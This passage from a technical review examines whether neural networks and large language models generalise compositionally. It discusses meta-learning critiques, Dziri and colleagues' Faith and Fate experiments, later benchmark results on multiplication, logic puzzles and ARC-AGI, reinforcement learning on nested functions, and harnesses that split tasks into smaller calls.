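Song and colleagues describe this as generalisation through composition, but the model is composing two attention operations, not several task rules. The task has only one rule, which is to copy whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Their experiment shows how attention can build a rule that applies to any token, but it does not show whether a network can chain several such rules.

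### Limits of the case against MLC

Lake and Baroni claimed that their networks generalise like people, which allows for some mistakes. Willkomm and colleagues tested the networks against the grammar, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how people would do on the altered rules or the chains of f and g. The closest human result is from Lake and colleagues, whose participants got 72.5% of answers right on six-word instructions that used three functions. People therefore seem unlikely to score near zero on the f and g chains, though that experiment used different functions and study examples.

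The networks are also tiny by current standards. Doubling the transformer's width from 128 to 256 raised its benchmark accuracy by only 2.1 points, so size does not seem to limit ordinary performance. But Willkomm and colleagues did not report chain test results for the wider network, and they trained each configuration only once.

Another gap is that they did not try broader training. Their main networks learned from Lake and Baroni's original episodes, which have short inputs and few functions per query. Tang and colleagues found that a network trained on functions with up to five arguments and outputs of up to 16 tokens still scored 96.0% on new episodes, using a similar circuit. Training on combinations may matter even more. In a visual version of MLC by Mondorf and colleagues, cited by Willkomm and colleagues, removing two-step combinations from training cut accuracy on three-step ones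 from 87% to 21%.

Training on more chains might therefore fix the failure with f and g, but Willkomm and colleagues expect that it would only add another familiar pattern and that the network would then fail on some other chain. To test this, they propose training on a wider range of grammars and checking whether the failure disappears or moves elsewhere.

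## Evidence from large pretrained language models

Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters as Lake and Baroni's networks and are pretrained on a vast range of text. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that even these models match patterns instead of reasoning compositionally. Later models have beaten many of the scores that argument relied on, usually by writing out their reasoning or working inside a larger program.

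### Three tasks drawn as graphs

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks that can each be solved by a known procedure. The first was multiplication, and the second was a logic puzzle in which the model uses clues to work out the owner, pet and other attributes of each house in a row. In the third, a classic dynamic programming exercise, the model picks numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking two adjacent numbers. From 3, 5, 4, −1, the right choice is 3 and 4, even though 5 is the largest number.

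The researchers described each procedure as a computation graph. Every value is a node, with arrows leading to it from the values that produced it. A simplified graph for 7 × 49 has five layers:

| Layer | Values |
|---|---|
| 0 | The digits 7, 4 and 9 |
| 1 | 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28 |
| 2 | From 63, write 3 and carry 6 |
| 3 | 28 + 6 = 34 |
| 4 | Join 34 and 3 to get 343 |

The longest path has four steps, so the graph's depth is 4. Dividing its nine nodes by this depth gives an average parallelism of 2.25, a rough measure of how many values the procedure handles at once.

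### Accuracy falls with size

ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew, and problems with more parallelism were harder. Putting worked examples in the prompt did not change the trend.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 number lists and 41,000 puzzles to test whether the models had simply had too little training on these tasks. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes used in training, but did badly on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out every intermediate value. GPT-3's failure was therefore one of productivity. Ramesh and colleagues' step-by-step models had handled new chains well, but those chains were no longer than the ones in training.

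The researchers also looked for grokking, a delayed improvement in generalisation, by training GPT-3 on multiplication for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000. They saw none. This is weak evidence that grokking would not occur with more training, since Kohli and colleagues' four-loop model needed about 2,000 passes on a different task.

### The argument from matched fragments

Dziri and colleagues' first explanation is that models recall pieces of computation from training and combine them. To test this, they took each value in a model's written working, along with everything that led to it, and counted how often that fragment occurred in the training data. Fragments from correctly answered problems were much more common than fragments from wrongly answered ones.

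This correlation has other possible explanations. For example, fragments with digits such as 0 and 1 might be both common and easy. The researchers could not look inside the models to see what the models used.

GPT-3 sometimes multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers correctly, although it had not been fine-tuned on products of that size. In 82.3% of those cases, its written working contained at least one mistake, so the answer can't simply have followed from the steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some products during pretraining. Pruthi and colleagues later found similar mismatches between working and answer in small models trained on string functions.

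Models can also get part of an answer right with a shortcut. The last digit of 7 × 49 depends only on 7 and 9. Dziri and colleagues measured such shortcuts with relative information gain,

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about part of the output and H(Y | X) is what remains once some of the inputs are known. It is 1 for the last digit of a product, given the last digits of both numbers. The models did learn shortcuts of this kind, so partly correct answers can make them look better at composing than they are.

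### The argument from accumulating errors

The second explanation is that small errors add up. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and a model that has gone wrong has at most a probability c of getting back to the right value. Its chance of being right after n steps, sₙ, then satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) sₙ₋₁ + c.

As n grows, this limit on accuracy approaches c / (c + ε). The table shows how strongly the result depends on the two probabilities.

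| Error per step | Recovery per step | Limit after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 5% | 92% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

Dziri and colleagues assume that models rarely recover from an error, because a wrong intermediate value seldom leads to the right answer by chance. But a model that checks its work can find and correct the error.

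The proof doesn't depend on attention and applies equally to a person working by hand who makes mistakes at a constant rate. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that transformers can in principle express solutions to all three tasks. The argument therefore identifies a practical problem with long computations but gives no reason to think that better training can't reduce it.

### The same tasks in 2025 and 2026

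The best models have become much better at multiplication. An informal test, *are llms any good at mental math*, used seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the first run, average accuracy across many models fell from 96% on the easiest product to 0% on the hardest. GPT-3.5 Turbo got two of the seven right. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through many steps in writing before they answer, got six right.

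*LLM Mental Math*, an update from June 2026, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 gave 35 correct answers out of 35. Some weaker models still struggled, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got only 10 right. It is unclear whether models improved on the hardest product, because the first run checked answers against a wrongly rounded value and would have marked a correct answer wrong. Even so, perfect scores on products of up to nine digits are far better than GPT-4's 59% on three digits.

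These scores don't show that the models can multiply large numbers without written steps, because a model with a code interpreter can pass the numbers to a program.

Improvement on logic puzzles is less complete. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) measures a puzzle's size by its number of possible solutions, which is (N!)^M for N houses and M attributes. A puzzle with four houses and four attributes has 331,776 possible solutions, and one with six of each has about 10¹⁷. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) cites a score of 88% for o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on an existing set of large puzzles, including some with four houses and five attributes. On *MultiZebraLogic*'s own puzzles with four houses and five attributes, which include irrelevant clues, o3-mini solved only 42%. The paper attributes the difference to those clues, but they lowered accuracy by only about 15 points,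 so something else probably also made the new puzzles harder.

More written reasoning does not always help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on grid puzzles from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8. When models chose how long to reason, longer reasoning often went with lower accuracy, especially for DeepSeek R1, though OpenAI's o3 showed no clear trend. A model may reason for longer because it is already stuck, so the length may not cause the errors.

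Models can also lose accuracy when one prompt contains several tasks that they can solve separately. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) cites evidence that extra tasks make models reason less about each one, and describes a way to reduce the loss, even in frontier models. Some failures on combined tasks may therefore come from how models divide their reasoning among the tasks.

Smaller models can still fail on very short chains. *Composition Collapse* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, all the facts it needed in the prompt. The model scored 94% to 97% on chains of spatial relations and 73% to 79% on family relations, but 0% on chains of numerical differences. It retrieved every fact correctly in 36 cases but got the final answer wrong in 32 of them.

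### Model size and semantic parsing

In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) examined whether larger models are better at compositional generalisation. They tested models with up to 540 billion parameters and compared three ways of teaching them semantic parsing, which means translating sentences into formal expressions, as in COGS.

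| Method | What changes | Effect of a larger model on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the weights | Usually none, or lower accuracy |
| Prompt tuning | A few learned vectors added to the input | More positive than for fine-tuning |
| In-context learning | Only the examples in the prompt | Higher accuracy |

In-context learning improved with model size, but much smaller fine-tuned models generally still did better. Larger models were better at the syntax of the formal language but more prone to certain kinds of overfitting.

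The results show that size alone did not solve the problem in 2022, and that the effect of size depends on how a model learns the task. This may be because fine-tuning on a narrow dataset lets a large model fit that dataset's particular combinations, whereas in-context learning leaves its existing abilities unchanged. Redhardt and colleagues' networks improved with size, but only when trained on enough tasks. Qiu and colleagues' study predates reasoning models, so it doesn't show how size affects a model trained to work through a problem in writing.

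### ARC-AGI-2 and an inferred architectural limit

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid and get every cell right. The changes combine familiar ideas, such as symmetry and counting, in unfamiliar ways.

Ingram and Merritt (2025), in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, trained a transformer with 1.7 million parameters on computer-generated versions of 400 earlier ARC tasks. It solved 2.34% of new grids generated this way and 0.34% of the grids in ARC-AGI-2. They then fine-tuned it separately on 302 of the 400 tasks. On 210 of these, it got more than 80% of the cells right but less than 10% of the complete grids. They concluded that transformers' failure on ARC "is not a matter of scale, data, or curriculum interference", but of architecture.

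The gap between cells and grids only weakly supports this. If a model gets 95% of cells right and its errors are independent, it will get only 0.6% of 100-cell grids entirely right. Any solver that often makes small mistakes would show such a gap, whether or not it can compose. Ingram and Merritt's stronger evidence comes from an earlier study that trained a separate vision transformer on each of 400 tasks, with up to a million examples per task. One of these models never solved its task, which involved packing shapes into a space. But a single task can't establish a limit for transformers in general.

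A small transformer trained with a different method scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about 20 times Ingram and Merritt's result. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training it from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The training data included the example pairs from the puzzles it then had to solve.

Large models have scored much higher. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's 2026 competition, where systems have to run offline, was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before.

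These scores weaken the argument that the 0.34% result reflects a limit that scale and data can't overcome. Ingram and Merritt had trained only one very small model, so they could not tell what a larger one would do. However, OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture, so the model's score alone can't prove that a standard transformer would succeed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The system runs an open model with 176 billion parameters as several independent agents, which write and test programs that transform the grids. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Much of the composition takes place in code, over many separate calls to the model, so the scores are also not evidence that attention can compose the required operations in one pass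 through the layers.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a later test that uses interactive games, can depend heavily on the harness, the program that passes information to a model and carries out its requests. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Even the lower score does not come from a single pass, because ARC Prize's harness lets the model keep notes between steps (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The notes include compact symbolic descriptions of each game. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes these descriptions as support for combining neural networks with symbols, but adds that outsiders don't know how robust the ability is or how the system works.

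### Reinforcement training on nested functions

After pretraining, reasoning models usually go through two more stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tries problems itself, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what each stage contributes to composition.

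Researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, 24 string functions and ten routing rules. A routing rule determines which earlier results go into the next function. A prompt might ask for f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)) without defining any of the functions, so the model had to rely on what it learned in training. The supervised stage of training used written solutions with correct final answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and the reward depended only on the final string.

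When both stages used only problems with three nested steps, the model still learned the individual functions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 points over supervised training alone. On new combinations at depths from two to eight, accuracy after supervised training alone fell rapidly as depth increased. Reinforcement learning kept it higher at every depth, by about 40 points on average. The gain was much smaller on combinations seen in training, which the supervised model already handled fairly well.

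Kong and colleagues trained copies of the same supervised model for 300 steps of reinforcement learning on different problems, then tested them on new depth-four combinations of functions. Training on the functions one at a time was not enough for the model to generalise to these combinations.

| Training | Accuracy at depth four |
|---|---|
| Supervised only, depth three | 4.8% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
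| Followed by reinforcement learning on three-step problems | 42.6% |

Ramesh and colleagues had also found that training on single functions did not teach small transformers to chain them. Kong and colleagues removed eight functions from the reinforcement stage. Adding them back on their own helped little with deeper problems, but adding combinations that used them restored much of the lost accuracy.

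Accuracy on new three-step combinations after reinforcement learning also depended on the supervised stage. It was 55% when that stage covered all the functions and 36% when it left out four. Results were best when the two stages had no combinations in common.

A formula in the paper explains why reinforcement learning needs something to build on. If a model uses a helpful step in a share p of its attempts, the step's share among successful attempts is higher by

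p(1 − p)Δ / r,

where Δ is how much the step raises the chance of success and r is the overall success rate. Suppose a model uses the step in 10% of attempts, succeeding 60% of the time with it and 20% without it. Its overall success rate is 24%, and the step appears in 25% of successes. Rewarding those successes makes the step more common. But if the model never uses the step, p is zero and there is nothing to strengthen.

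Kong and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning separates worked solutions into reusable parts. The accuracy results fit this account, but the main experiments did not trace such parts inside the model. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because the researchers held out sequences of functions and routing rules but not the overall functions that those sequences compute. One routing rule passes only the first step's result to the third step, so changing the second function doesn't change the answer. Some "new" sequences could therefore be equivalent to training sequences. This could raise the scores, but it doesn't readily explain why three-step practice helped so much more than practice on single functions.

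### Programs that divide a task into familiar calls

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models to work inside a harness that divides long tasks into short ones. The harness, called a Recursive Language Model (RLM), keeps the long input outside the model. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends them to fresh calls of a language model and combines the answers. In most other harnesses, the model has to read a growing record of everything it has done.

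Suppose the task is to count how many of 10,000 questions ask about a place. The main model can write a loop that sends out 50 questions per call for labelling and adds up the results. With 80,000 questions, the loop runs eight times as long, but no call receives a longer input. Zhang and colleagues describe such a task as "locally in-distribution", because every call is of a familiar kind even if the whole task is new.

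They trained a model with 30 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on short tasks only and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Three of the six tasks were:

| Task | Training input, in tokens | Test input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Finding items in a long text | 32,000 to 64,000, with two items | 2 to 4 million, with eight items |
| Following links in a graph | Up to 128,000 | 256,000 to 1 million |
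| Labelling and counting questions | 32,000 | 256,000 |

As the RLM improved on its short training tasks, it also improved on long ones. Without a harness, the model often improved on the short tasks but struggled on the long ones. On tasks that ordinary code could solve alone, such as following links, a harness that only ran code also generalised well. Calls to the language model were important when every item needed a judgement about meaning. The strategy also carried over between subjects. For example, a model trained to sort questions by type did better at identifying spam.

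Transfer was weaker on eight harder benchmarks that did not share a clear structure with the training tasks. The table shows average scores for two models.

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM before further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM after reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM after fine-tuning on tailored tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

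The harness initially made the weaker model worse, and training on short tasks only brought it back to where it would have been without a harness. The highest score required help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which studied separate examples from each benchmark, worked out a program that could solve them and built practice tasks that the same program could solve. The fine-tuned model therefore learned to divide up tasks in ways that the stronger model had chosen.

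Zhang and colleagues also joined tasks into chains of four, in which solving one task unlocked the next. The fine-tuned model solved the individual tasks 97.5% of the time, so it would solve about 90% of chains if its errors were independent. It solved 55.2%, even with two attempts at each task. After further training to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole system, it solved 77.5%. Suggesting this strategy in the prompt, without the further training, lowered the score to 47.2%.

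### Whether attention or the program does the composing

In the counting example, the program divides the input, stores the results and adds them up. Attention helps label each batch, but it doesn't carry results from one batch to another. The program's loop treats every batch the same way. Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded this kind of guarantee, and here it comes from a programming language, which is a conventional symbol system.

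However, the main model has to write the program, which is itself a compositional task because it must choose suitable operations and put them in the right order. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train these decisions but not the labelling calls, which relied on the model's existing abilities. The improvement came from better programs, which the model wrote one token at a time with earlier tokens available as input. Attention contributes to that process, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the composition attention performs in any single forward pass.

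*ABACUS* (2026) estimates how much the parts of one such system contribute. The system uses programs to combine judgements from a language model whose weights stay fixed. It averaged 84.65% on nine tasks, while the same model scored 70.00% when answering directly with an optimised prompt. A matched control without the generated method for combining judgements scored 79.71%, so that method added about 5 points. Replacing the model's judgements with uniform scores cut accuracy to 44.49%, so on these tasks the programs depended heavily on what the model already understood.

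### Unknown training data and unpublished architectures

Researchers can rarely check which combinations a large pretrained model has seen, because its developers seldom release all the training data. Hidden test sets such as ARC-AGI-2's keep models from memorising the answers, but models can still practise on similar puzzles. Pruthi and colleagues found with LiveCodeBench that familiar problems can help a model even when they appear in a new form. Kong and colleagues reduced this difficulty by hiding the function definitions and controlling which combinations the model practised, though it may still have learned similar string operations in pretraining.

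Outsiders also can't examine the computation inside closed models. They don't know how many layers GPT-6.2 Astra has, what kind of attention it uses or whether it repeats layers like a looped model, and they can't run tests like those Tang and colleagues used to trace attention heads. Comparisons between generations are hard to interpret because size, training data, training methods and written reasoning can all change at once. The rise in multiplication scores since GPT-4 therefore can't show how much self-attention contributed.
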